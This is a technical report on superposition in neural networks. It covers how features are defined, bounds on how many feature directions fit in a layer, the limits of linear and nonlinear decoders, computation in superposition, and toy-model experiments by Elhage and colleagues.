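# Superposition and the number of features in language models

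## What features, dimensions and superposition are

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by giving those properties overlapping directions. Researchers call these properties features. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network computes its output. If the hypothesis holds for language models, a model whose internal vectors are a few thousand numbers long could represent far more than a few thousand features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. It is less settled whether large language models do the same. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as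 a hypothesis.

### From token to activation vector

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, which means that they process the tokens through a stack of layers. The model starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token, the token's embedding. The first layer computes something from these lists and adds the result to them, the next layer does the same with the sums, and so on up the stack. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token position separately. For one token, then:

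vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The running total at a given layer is the token's activation vector at that layer. It has d entries, where d is the model's width. The running total across the layers is called the residual stream. When a model reads "bank" in a sentence about a river, the activation vector starts as the embedding of "bank", and the layers can then add the information that it means a riverbank.

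The MLP multiplies the activation vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, whose entries are called neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to width d. One common nonlinear function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, it makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons. Nothing in the residual stream has this effect. Rotating all its axes and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would give the same model, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate of the residual stream to be meaningful.

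A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. To detect whether text is in French, for example, the researcher collects activation vectors from French and English sentences and fits a direction w whose dot product with the activation vector is high for French and low for English. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For two vectors of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about the language of the text. To find out whether the model uses that information, the researcher has to intervene, for instance by changing the activation vector along w and observing the output.

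### What counts as a feature

Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to count them. The simplest definition is any property that a person would recognise. This is easy to apply but too narrow. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold. It might rely on some important chemical structure that people do not yet understand, and it would be odd to say that the structure becomes a feature only when somebody works out what it is.

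Elhage and colleagues prefer a definition that does not depend on human judgment, though they say they are not overly attached to it. They define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They reason that a small network has too few neurons to give each feature its own, while a large enough network would have enough. They concede that the definition is slightly circular. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) adds that nobody knows when a network is "sufficiently large". This objection seems right, and it makes counting difficult, because the number of features in a model would then depend on a bigger model that nobody has trained.

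Other researchers define features by what the model computes. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines each layer's features as the results of simple functions applied to the previous layer's features. For example, "both of these inputs are present" can be a feature in one layer, and "at least one such pair is present" a feature in the next. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) likewise counts intermediate results of a computation as features. Barez and colleagues' definition similarly requires that whatever carries the feature both predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it, so that increasing or decreasing whatever carries the feature changes what the model does.

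A hypothetical case shows how these definitions can give different answers for the same model. Suppose a model has just read "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and the property of interest is the sentence's truth. People recognise truth as a property, so if the activations track it, it counts as one feature under the definition by human recognition. Suppose also that a much larger network would have separate neurons for true claims about geography, true claims about arithmetic and several other kinds of true claim, but none for truth in general. By the larger-network definition, the model then has several features instead of one. Finally, suppose the model's later layers never use any of these features, and predict the next word from something else, such as how often claims of this sort appear in reference books. By the computational definition, that frequency is a feature, though few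 people would think to look for it, and truth is not, even if a probe can read it from the activations with high accuracy.

The word "feature" is also ambiguous in another way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can mean a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, or the thing inside the model that represents that property. Philosophers call these the content and the vehicle of a representation. Here, "feature" means the property, and its vehicle is usually a direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers have used the word for neurons, directions and nodes of circuits, and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition into parts. If they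 are right, we can't say how many features a model has without first specifying what the decomposition is for.

### Directions that overlap

Most work on superposition takes for granted some form of the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model represents a feature as a direction in activation space, and represents how strongly the feature is present as the distance along that direction. With m features, the activation vector h is then a weighted sum:

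h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and xᵢ is its strength on the current input. In the best-known example, which comes from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The features can be complicated functions of the text, because only the last step, from strengths to activation vector, has to be linear. One practical reason to expect networks to work like this is that a layer begins by taking dot products between its weights and the incoming vector, so it can detect a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

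The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that models represent all features as directions, and the weak version says that they represent some features this way. As evidence for the weak version, Barez and colleagues cite the success of linear probes and experiments in which adding a direction to a model's activations changes its behaviour as expected. They also list many representations that are not linear, and regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The same caveat applies to superposition, because a count of directions misses anything a model stores in another way.

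Superposition is the case where m is larger than d. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another, so with more features than that, some of the directions must overlap. The overlap has a cost, which appears when one tries to read a feature back by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation vector:

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j, of xⱼ times wᵢ · wⱼ)

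The first term is the correct answer. The sum in brackets is interference, the error that other active features cause. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles or if no other feature is active. That is why sparsity matters so much here. Sparsity means that only a few of all possible features are active on any one input. This is plausible enough for text, since most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause about music.

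Definitions of superposition vary slightly. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) counts two features as in superposition whenever their dot product is not zero. This includes two directions that are not quite perpendicular in a thousand-dimensional space, which Elhage and colleagues' criterion excludes because a suitable linear readout can still recover both strengths exactly. This report uses the stricter definition, in which the features must outnumber the dimensions.

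The smallest good example has a width of two and five features, A to E, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.31. Features that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of −0.81. With every active feature at strength 1, the dot-product readings are as follows.

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
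|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B (neighbours) | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C (not neighbours) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU removes the interference. This leaves A at 0.69, which the next layer can scale back up to 1. When the neighbours A and B are both active, A's reading is 1.31 instead of 1, but the two largest readings still belong to A and B. When A and C are active, the highest reading belongs to B, which is absent. No other readout could fix this, because the activation vector is exactly the one that B alone would produce at strength 0.62. When all five features are active, they cancel and the activation vector is zero.

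The arrangement works as long as the features rarely occur together. If each of the five is independently present on 10% of inputs, two or more occur together on about 8% of inputs, but if each is present on half of inputs, that figure rises to about 81%. A small network trained by Elhage and colleagues learned the pentagon arrangement once each feature was absent 90% of the time.

The clean-up step used a ReLU, which is nonlinear, and it can matter whether recovering a feature requires a nonlinear step. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives separate definitions for superposed features that a linear readout can recover and those that only a nonlinear readout can. Interference also affects researchers. Someone who screens for manipulation by checking whether an activation vector points the same way as those from known examples may get a false positive from an unrelated feature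 with a similar direction.

### Polysemantic neurons

Researchers first noticed the problem in individual neurons. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Superposition would explain this, because if a layer holds more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. The two terms are not synonyms, though people sometimes treat them that way because of this connection.

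A layer with two neurons, whose values can rise or fall from a resting level, might represent two features. The first feature raises both neurons by 0.71. The second raises one neuron by 0.71 and lowers the other by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the features' directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere, and there are as many dimensions as features. The features lie along axes turned 45 degrees from the neurons. Similarly, if a thousand features in a thousand neurons are rotated together, almost every neuron responds to a mixture, although each feature still has its own dimension. Turning the axes back removes the polysemanticity completely in these cases, but no rotation can do that for the pentagon.

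The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda also writes, in a glossary passage quoted in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, that neuron superposition implies polysemanticity but not the other way round. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence about the number of features, because they would appear if features outnumbered neurons, but also if there were few features and their directions didn't line up with individual neurons.

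### Where the idea came from, and why the number matters

Much of this is older than its present name. Hinton and colleagues discussed in 1986 how a network can spread a concept over many units, and mathematicians who study compressed sensing have long known that one can often recover a long vector from a shorter one if most entries of the long vector are zero. Work on word embeddings came closer to the current idea. Arora and colleagues proposed that the embedding of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses, and looked for those vectors with a method that allows more vectors than dimensions. Gabriel Goh tried a similar decomposition on the internal vectors of other networks. In 2020 Olah and colleagues, trying to explain an image classifier neuron by neuron, found neurons that responded to unrelated things and suggested superposition as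 the reason. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition directly in 2022, in small networks trained on artificial data whose features they knew in advance. Nobody has a list of the features in a large model, so researchers look for them with tools such as the sparse autoencoder. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this tool to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

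Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features for safety reasons. The claim that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone covers everything in the model, so inspection can support it only if the inspector has some way to go through all the features. If the list is partial, a worrying feature could be among those not yet found.

The same difficulty arises in finding out what a model itself takes to be true. A feature is belief-like if it tracks whether a statement is true according to someone, such as the model, a speaker, a character in a story or a group of people. If a model has only a handful of belief-like features, a researcher could hope to find them all, compare them on statements where they disagree, and test which of them drives the model's own answers. If it has thousands, nobody can do this by inspection, and a probe that separates true statements from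 false ones may have picked up any feature that matches the labels. Superposition allows a model to have thousands of belief-like features but doesn't show that it does, since a model could have millions of features of which only a few concern what anyone takes to be true.

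## How many features a layer can store, read back and compute with

A layer's capacity can mean three things: how many feature directions fit into its activation space without overlapping much, how many simultaneously active features a decoder can read back from one activation vector, and how many new features the layer can compute from the ones it receives. A decoder here is any procedure that estimates each feature's strength from an activation vector. The three numbers are very different. A space of width 4,096 has room for more than 10¹⁷ directions with pairwise overlaps of at most 0.2, but the simplest guarantee that dot products will always read such features correctly covers only inputs with at most two of them active.

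### How many directions fit

Far more than the 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions fit if small overlaps are acceptable, and one can prove this by choosing directions at random. For each entry of each direction, toss a fair coin and write +1/√d or −1/√d. Every direction then has length 1. The dot product of two such directions is an average of d terms, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, so it is usually close to zero. Its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.016 for a width of 4,096. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent terms, limits the chance of a large overlap:

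chance that two given directions overlap by more than ε ≤ 2·exp(−dε²/2)

Among m directions there are fewer than m²/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair exceeds the limit is therefore below m²·exp(−dε²/2). If this number is at most 1, some outcome of the coin tosses has no pair over the limit, so a suitable set of directions exists. That is the case whenever

m ≤ exp(dε²/4)

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) begin their analysis in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* with this argument. For d = 4,096, it guarantees about 28,000 directions at ε = 0.1 and about 6×10¹⁷ at ε = 0.2, because doubling ε quadruples the exponent. The formula gives a lower bound, and sometimes a loose one. At ε = 0.05 it guarantees only 13 directions, though 4,096 perpendicular ones fit. For somewhat larger overlaps it is close to the best possible, since a theorem by Noga Alon implies that no arrangement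 can improve the exponent by more than a factor of about log(1/ε).

Researchers often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for the same exponential count. According to the lemma, one can map any m points into a space of roughly log(m)/ε² dimensions while changing the distances between them by only a small percentage, set by ε. If the points are m perpendicular unit vectors, their images are nearly perpendicular. The lemma also applies to any other arrangement of points. For example, if related features form clusters in a large space, the clusters remain after mapping to a smaller one.

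The Welch bound gives a minimum for the overlap instead. For m directions of length 1 in d dimensions, with m larger than d,

largest overlap ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) derive this lower bound on the largest overlap from a square table of the dot products between all pairs of directions. For m unit-length directions in d dimensions, the diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to m, but at most d of them are nonzero. The squares of the eigenvalues must then add up to at least m²/d, and their sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries. Subtracting m for the diagonal leaves a total squared overlap of at least m(m − d)/d. Dividing by the m(m − 1) other entries gives an average of at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), and the largest overlap is at least the square root of that average.

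For a width of 4,096, the minimum overlap is 0.011 with 8,192 directions and 0.0156 with a million, and it never exceeds 1/64 no matter how many directions there are. The unavoidable overlap is therefore small, and random directions are close to this minimum on average.

Even directions that meet the Welch bound exactly can have the same problem as the pentagon, where different combinations of features gave the same activation vector. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with red at one third and no green or blue, has the same vector as a salmon pink with red at full strength and green and blue at two thirds, because equal amounts of the three colours cancel. If at most two of the three colours are present, each vector stands for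 only one mixture.

### How many features a decoder can read back

Suppose that k features are active at strength 1 and that their directions are random. Reading any feature by a dot product then picks up about k overlaps, each with a typical size of 1/√d and a random sign. Because many of them cancel, their sum grows with √k rather than with k, so the typical interference is

√(k/d)

With a width of 4,096, the interference is about 0.05 for 10 active features and 0.16 for 100. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) estimate the interference in a small network using the smallest average overlap that the Welch bound allows, and get nearly the same value. Spacing the directions better would therefore hardly reduce the interference on average, at least if the features are active independently of one another.

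Without errors, a present feature would read 1 and an absent one 0. An error of 0.16 is small compared with that gap, but a layer that represents a million features has a million readings that can go wrong. Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve and that the decoder reports every feature whose reading exceeds 0.5. With 100 active features, it reports nearly all of them, along with about 690 that are absent. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 reduces the false alarms to about one, but the decoder then misses five or six of the active features. With only 10 active features, a cut-off of 0.5 is ten standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so it practically never fails. The number of features active at once therefore matters much more than the total number.

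A nonlinear decoder can do better. The classical method of compressed sensing finds the list of feature strengths that produces the observed activation vector with the smallest total strength. Candès, Tao and Donoho showed in 2006 that, for suitable directions, including random ones, and a width of order k·log(m/k), this recovers any list with at most k active features exactly. It does better than a dot product, which reads one feature at a time, because it solves for all the features together. When it counts a feature as active, it also accounts for the interference that this feature causes in every other reading.

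However, the method requires the decoder to know the feature directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic and turns to methods that estimate the directions and strengths together. Researchers who study a trained network also have to estimate both.

Some codes need even less width. A layer could work like computer memory and store the index numbers of the k active features next to their strengths, which takes a width of order k. But a small error in an index number would replace one feature with a completely different one, while a small error in a sum of directions changes each reading only slightly. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, argues that such an index code would also be very hard to learn by gradient descent, the usual method of training networks.

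### The cost of a linear decoder

Garg and colleagues studied linear decoders, which have one fixed reading direction for each feature. They require every reading to be within ε of the true strength on every input with at most k active features. One way to achieve this is to keep all overlaps below ε/k, since k such overlaps add up to less than ε even if none cancel. The packing formula gives a width of order k²·log m for this. The same reasoning applies to the earlier counts if a linear decoder must keep every error below 0.5. The 28,000 directions with overlaps up to 0.1 then allow five active features, and the 6×10¹⁷ directions with overlaps up to 0.2 allow two.

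Garg and colleagues proved that no arrangement of features avoids this requirement, even if the decoder reads a feature along a different direction from the one that represents it. The width d must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Their proof uses the table of overlaps between all reading directions and all feature directions, whose rank is at most d. By Alon's theorem, a table with entries near 1 on the diagonal and tiny entries everywhere else must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then implies that there are so many of these pairs that some feature receives interference of this size from at least 2k others. At least k of these shift its reading the same way, so an input on which only those k features are active puts the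 reading off by more than ε.

Such an input may be very rare. Vompa showed that if the feature directions are random, a width of order k·log m is enough for a linear decoder to succeed with high probability on any given set of k active features. The width has to grow quadratically with k only if the decoder must succeed on every combination of features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for a decoder that takes dot products, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. At width d, it finds the right features for almost all random sets of up to about d/log m features, but if it has to work for every set, the limit is only about √d.

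The table compares the widths that these proofs require for a million features. In the two linear rows, every reading must be within 0.5 of its true value, so that a cut-off can separate present features from absent ones. The middle row allows a 1% chance of failure.

| Decoder and guarantee | Width that suffices | 10 active | 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, every input | constant × k·ln(m/k) | 115 × constant | 920 × constant |
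| Linear, a given set of features | 8k·ln(200m) | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Linear, every input | 16k²·ln(m) | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

With 100 active features, the guarantee for every input requires more than twice as many dimensions as there are features. Giving each feature its own dimension would take fewer, so superposition would be pointless. The number of features can in theory grow exponentially with the width, but we can conclude little from this about a layer of ordinary width unless very few features are active at once.

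The guarantee for a given set of features seems more applicable to a language model than the guarantee for every input, since ordinary text isn't chosen to make a decoder fail. But Vompa's proof assumes random directions, and training may arrange the directions to suit combinations of features common in the data. For example, "Christmas" and "December" could share much of a direction, which helps a decoder as long as they occur together, but Vompa points out that the model may also need to understand "Christmas in July". If someone deliberately searches for combinations that fool a decoder, the guarantee for every input is the relevant one.

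### What this means for linear probes

A linear probe is a linear decoder for one feature, so these limits apply to probes too. Garg and colleagues extended their lower bound to features that are either present or absent, where the probe's reading only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. The bound still holds if the probe adds a constant and applies a function such as the ReLU. A probe may therefore do well on ordinary test sentences and still fail when an unusual combination of other features is active.

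A poor score doesn't prove that the model lacks the feature either. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single dimension. The first adds 1 to the activation and the second subtracts 1. If the features are rarely active, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, because it fails only when both are active. But the best linear estimate of either feature's strength explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are.

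A probe can read a feature accurately without pointing in the direction the model uses to represent it. In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but the probe for each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, so both probes read their features perfectly. They also construct an extreme case in which each feature's probe is almost perpendicular to the feature's own direction. Adding the probe direction to the activation vector to strengthen the feature would then mostly add something else. This extreme case can't occur if the probes and feature directions all have lengths close to 1, but a trained network isn't guaranteed to meet that condition.

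The model faces similar limits, because each neuron in the next layer starts by computing a dot product. But a model has many layers, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do nonlinear decoding step by step. It is not yet known whether trained models do this, but if they do, they could pack features more densely than a linear probe can read.

### How many features a layer can compute

A model has to combine features as well as store them. Suppose one feature is "this text is in French" and another is "this text is a recipe". A layer can compute "French recipe" with a single neuron that adds the two strengths, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, which is a logical AND. If the layer computed the AND of every pair of 1,000 features this way, it would need 499,500 neurons.

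*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) develops an idea of Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni that needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron takes its input from a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is active whenever at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether the text is a French recipe, one averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both "French" and "recipe". If both features are present, all of these neurons are active. If only "French" is present, a few may still be active because their subsets contain another feature that is present, but this is rare when few features are present at once, so the average stays close to zero.

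With this design, the number of neurons needed to make all pairs readable grows only as a power of log m. If the input features are in superposition, one of their theorems gives a width of about √m, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on the allowed error. These rates describe growth for very large m, and the ignored factors can be enormous. The bound for separate inputs includes the eighth power of log₂ m, which Shi and colleagues calculate is about 25 billion for a million features, more than the number of neurons in any actual layer.

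Computing over many layers is harder because errors build up. Hänni and colleagues show that a linear probe can separate each of two features even when no MLP layer could make their AND separable, so a successful probe doesn't show that the next layer could compute with the feature. They limit the build-up of errors by keeping the errors small and inserting layers that round each feature back towards 0 or 1. They state that a network of width d can then imitate a circuit with about d^1.5 logical operations per layer, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

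Adler and Shavit derived the first upper limits on such computation in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, essentially by counting. Suppose a network must be able to compute any list of F pairwise ANDs, in any order, depending on its parameter settings. There are at least F! such lists (the number of ways to order F items), and each needs different settings, so the parameters must hold about F·log F bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, n neurons per layer and a fixed number of bits per parameter has about n² parameters, so F can be at most of order n²/log n. For 4,096 neurons per layer, that is about 1.4 million, up to a constant factor. They proved a similar limit for networks that may make some errors.

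This limit is far lower than the exponential number of features a layer can merely represent. It also suggests that the number of parameters is a better guide than the width to how many features a network can compute. Adler and Shavit came close to the limit with a network that computes the ANDs exactly, using about √F·log F neurons. They sort the input features by how many outputs each affects. A feature that affects only a few outputs goes to groups of neurons assigned to those outputs, and these groups overlap so the outputs can share neurons. Because the network removes its errors, one can stack as many copies as needed.

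Hänni and colleagues' design appears to break this limit. It makes about m²/2 pairs readable with a width of about √m, whereas Adler and Shavit's formula would require a width of at least order m for that many outputs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares Adler and Shavit's higher capacity with the d^1.5 figure for deep circuits, and links the higher capacity to applying a threshold after each stage. Shi and colleagues reply, in effect, that exact readout can't be the whole explanation, since a linear readout with an error below one half also becomes exact after thresholding. They point to a difference in the tasks. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the network needs no parameters to specify which pairs to compute, while Adler and Shavit's limit applies to a network that can be set to compute any list of pairs. This seems right, and it means that the limit doesn't cap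 the number of features in a network built for one particular task.

How many features a layer can compute with also depends on what counts as a failure. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a single layer that computes logical operations from features with random directions. It finds that making the expected number of errors vanish can take more dimensions than making every output correct with high probability. The outputs share the same readings, so a rare input can cause many errors at once. For example, if one input in a thousand produced 10,000 errors and the rest none, every output would be correct for 99.9% of inputs, but the layer would average ten errors per input.

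### Whether training finds these solutions

People chose the weights in all these designs. Braun and colleagues (2025) tested whether training would produce something similar. They trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features, and it did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50. But Shi and colleagues report that a later study traced this advantage to the set-up, which mixed the features linearly into the target outputs, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing.

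Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, repeated the task without the mixing. When they penalised the square of the error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they penalised the fourth power, which counts large errors much more heavily, it handled all 100 about equally well. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons made the second feature the strongest output in every pair they tested. The outputs were imperfect, rising only about 0.81 for each unit of input. This is fairly good evidence that a small network can learn to compute more functions than it has neurons, but the result depended heavily on the training objective. Language models usually learn to predict text,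 which is a different objective from either of these.

Training may also reach a solution unlike those mathematicians designed. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied a small model of computing all pairwise ANDs and found dense circuits where the theoretical designs use sparse connections. Its model had plenty of parameters and did not come close to the theoretical limits.

Many features can be read from a layer even before it is trained, so being able to read a feature doesn't prove that the layer learned to compute it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND of sparse inputs. To read "French recipe", one adds up the activations of the neurons whose weights for "French" and "recipe" have the same sign, subtracts those of the other neurons, and scales the result. The 28,000 nearly perpendicular directions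 also fit into a space of width 4,096 without any training. Mathematically, there is room for many features if few are active at once, but experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model uses that room.

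## Small trained models, and a test of their predictions on token vectors

The most direct evidence that training can produce superposition comes from networks small enough to inspect completely. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks on artificial data in which they knew all the features, so they could see from a network's weights which features it represented and how it arranged them.

### The experiment

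Each input is a list of m numbers, x₁ to xₘ, one for the strength of each feature. A feature is absent, with strength 0, with a fixed probability. Otherwise its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into an activation vector h with only d entries, where d is smaller than m, and then rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions w₁ to wₘ. Training sets both their lengths and their angles, and a column of length zero means the network has dropped that feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the dot product of h with each feature direction. The network then adds a constant to each dot product and applies a ReLU, which is the same clean-up step as in the pentagon example.

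Training minimises the error in the rebuilt list:

L = average over inputs of the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features i

The weight Iᵢ is the feature's importance. Some features help more than others with a given task. For example, a feature for floppy ears is very useful for telling dog breeds apart.

Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity, the importances, the number of features and the width. They also trained the same network without the ReLU. One experiment used 20 features and a width of 5, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, it also stored extra ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, beginning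 with the less important features. At high sparsity, all the features were in superposition. A network with 80 features and a width of 20 behaved similarly.

The ReLU matters because, as with the pentagon, it can remove the interference when only one feature is active. Without it, any overlap between two represented features adds to the error, and one can prove that representing more than d features never helps. With the ReLU, superposition adds error mainly when several features are active together.

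### The smallest case

Two features, A and B, and one dimension are enough to show the trade-off. Suppose A and B are equally important, each is active independently with probability p, and an active feature's strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. To illustrate, the following calculation fixes the weights at simple values rather than taking them from a trained network.

One option is to give the dimension to A and drop B. The network then rebuilds A perfectly, and its best guess for B is always B's average, p/2. The error is B's variance:

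cost of dropping B = p/3 − p²/4

The other option is to place A and B in opposite directions, so that h is A's strength minus B's strength. The outputs are ReLU(h) for A and ReLU(−h) for B. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 give outputs of 0.5 and 0. The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers averages 1/6, so the two errors together average 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², which gives

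cost of sharing = p²/3

Sharing gives a lower loss than dropping B whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, the loss is 0.031 with B dropped and 0.003 with sharing. If both are always active, the loss is 0.083 with B dropped and 0.333 with sharing.

The threshold also depends on B's importance. If B's importance is I, with I at most 1, then by the same calculation sharing gives a lower loss when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). If B is one tenth as important as A, sharing is worthwhile only if the features are active on less than 16% of inputs. The threshold is lower for a less important B because B's presence also causes errors in A, which count for more.

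Training can adjust a network's weights and constants, so the switch may happen at a somewhat different point. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance, discarding the worst and averaging the rest. They found sharp boundaries, which they call a phase change, between three outcomes for the second feature: the network drops it, stores it opposite the first, or gives it the whole dimension. The loss for each arrangement changes smoothly with p, but the arrangement with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two loss curves cross.

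### Fractions of a dimension

With more features, the networks found more complicated arrangements. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets by its feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / (the sum, over every feature j including i, of (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²)

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator is about 1 if the network represents the feature fully, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. For two features in opposite directions, the denominator is 1 + 1, so each has half a dimension. For five features arranged in a regular pentagon, it is 1 + 2(0.31²) + 2(0.81²), or 2.5, so each has two fifths of a dimension.

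In networks with 400 equally important features and a width of 30, these values clustered at a few fractions as the sparsity changed. The fractions correspond to regular shapes:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions used | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

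The networks arranged features in the 30-dimensional space in small groups, with each group perpendicular to the others. For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle, whose features each had two thirds of a dimension, and a pair pointing in opposite directions, whose features each had half a dimension. Features in different groups do not interfere, which limits how many errors can add up on one input.

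Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly specific to the toy model. The best arrangement was also hard to find with gradient descent, so in their two-dimensional experiments they trained each network several times and kept the result with the lowest error. A large language model is usually trained in full only once, so there is little reason to expect neat pentagons in it.

A more useful result for counting features, from the same experiment, is that doubling the network's width only doubled the number of features it learned. This is compatible with the exponential number of directions that fit into a space. Each feature had a fixed chance of being active, so a network that stored twice as many features also had twice as many active at once.

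Guo and colleagues varied the average number of active features, k, separately from the total number of features, m. At small widths, their networks represented some features and dropped the others, even though all the features were equally frequent and equally important. The number represented was still larger than the width. As the width grew, the networks represented more features, and eventually all of them. In their theory, the width at which this happens is proportional to k·ln(m/k) if k is large but much smaller than m. With 50 active features, going from 10,000 total features to a million less than doubles this width, while going from 50 to 100 active features among 10,000 raises it by about 74%. We therefore can't infer much about a language model's number of features from its width unless we also know how many are active at once.

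### What the set-up assumes

The experiment makes several assumptions that may not hold for a language model. The experimenter supplies a list of features, which are sparse and, in the basic version, independent. The network's only task is to reconstruct these features, so every feature is worth storing to some extent. In a language model trained on text, a feature is useful only if it helps predict the next token. Elhage and colleagues conclude that neural networks have superposition in at least some conditions, but that it is very unclear how much of what else they found applies to real networks. Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions.

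#### Features that differ in frequency

Elhage and colleagues took the pentagon network, in which each feature was active on 5% of inputs, and made one feature rarer. The other four moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect in large networks whose feature frequencies followed a power law. The more frequent features received more of the space and less interference, and the rare ones were the last to get a direction. A network can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions and still leave out a particular rare one.

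#### Features that occur together

In the two-feature calculation, correlations matter because sharing a dimension causes error only on inputs where both features are active. If that happens with probability q, the expected error is q/3. Features that never occur together can therefore share a dimension without error. If they always occur together, q equals p, and placing them in opposite directions gives a larger error than dropping one.

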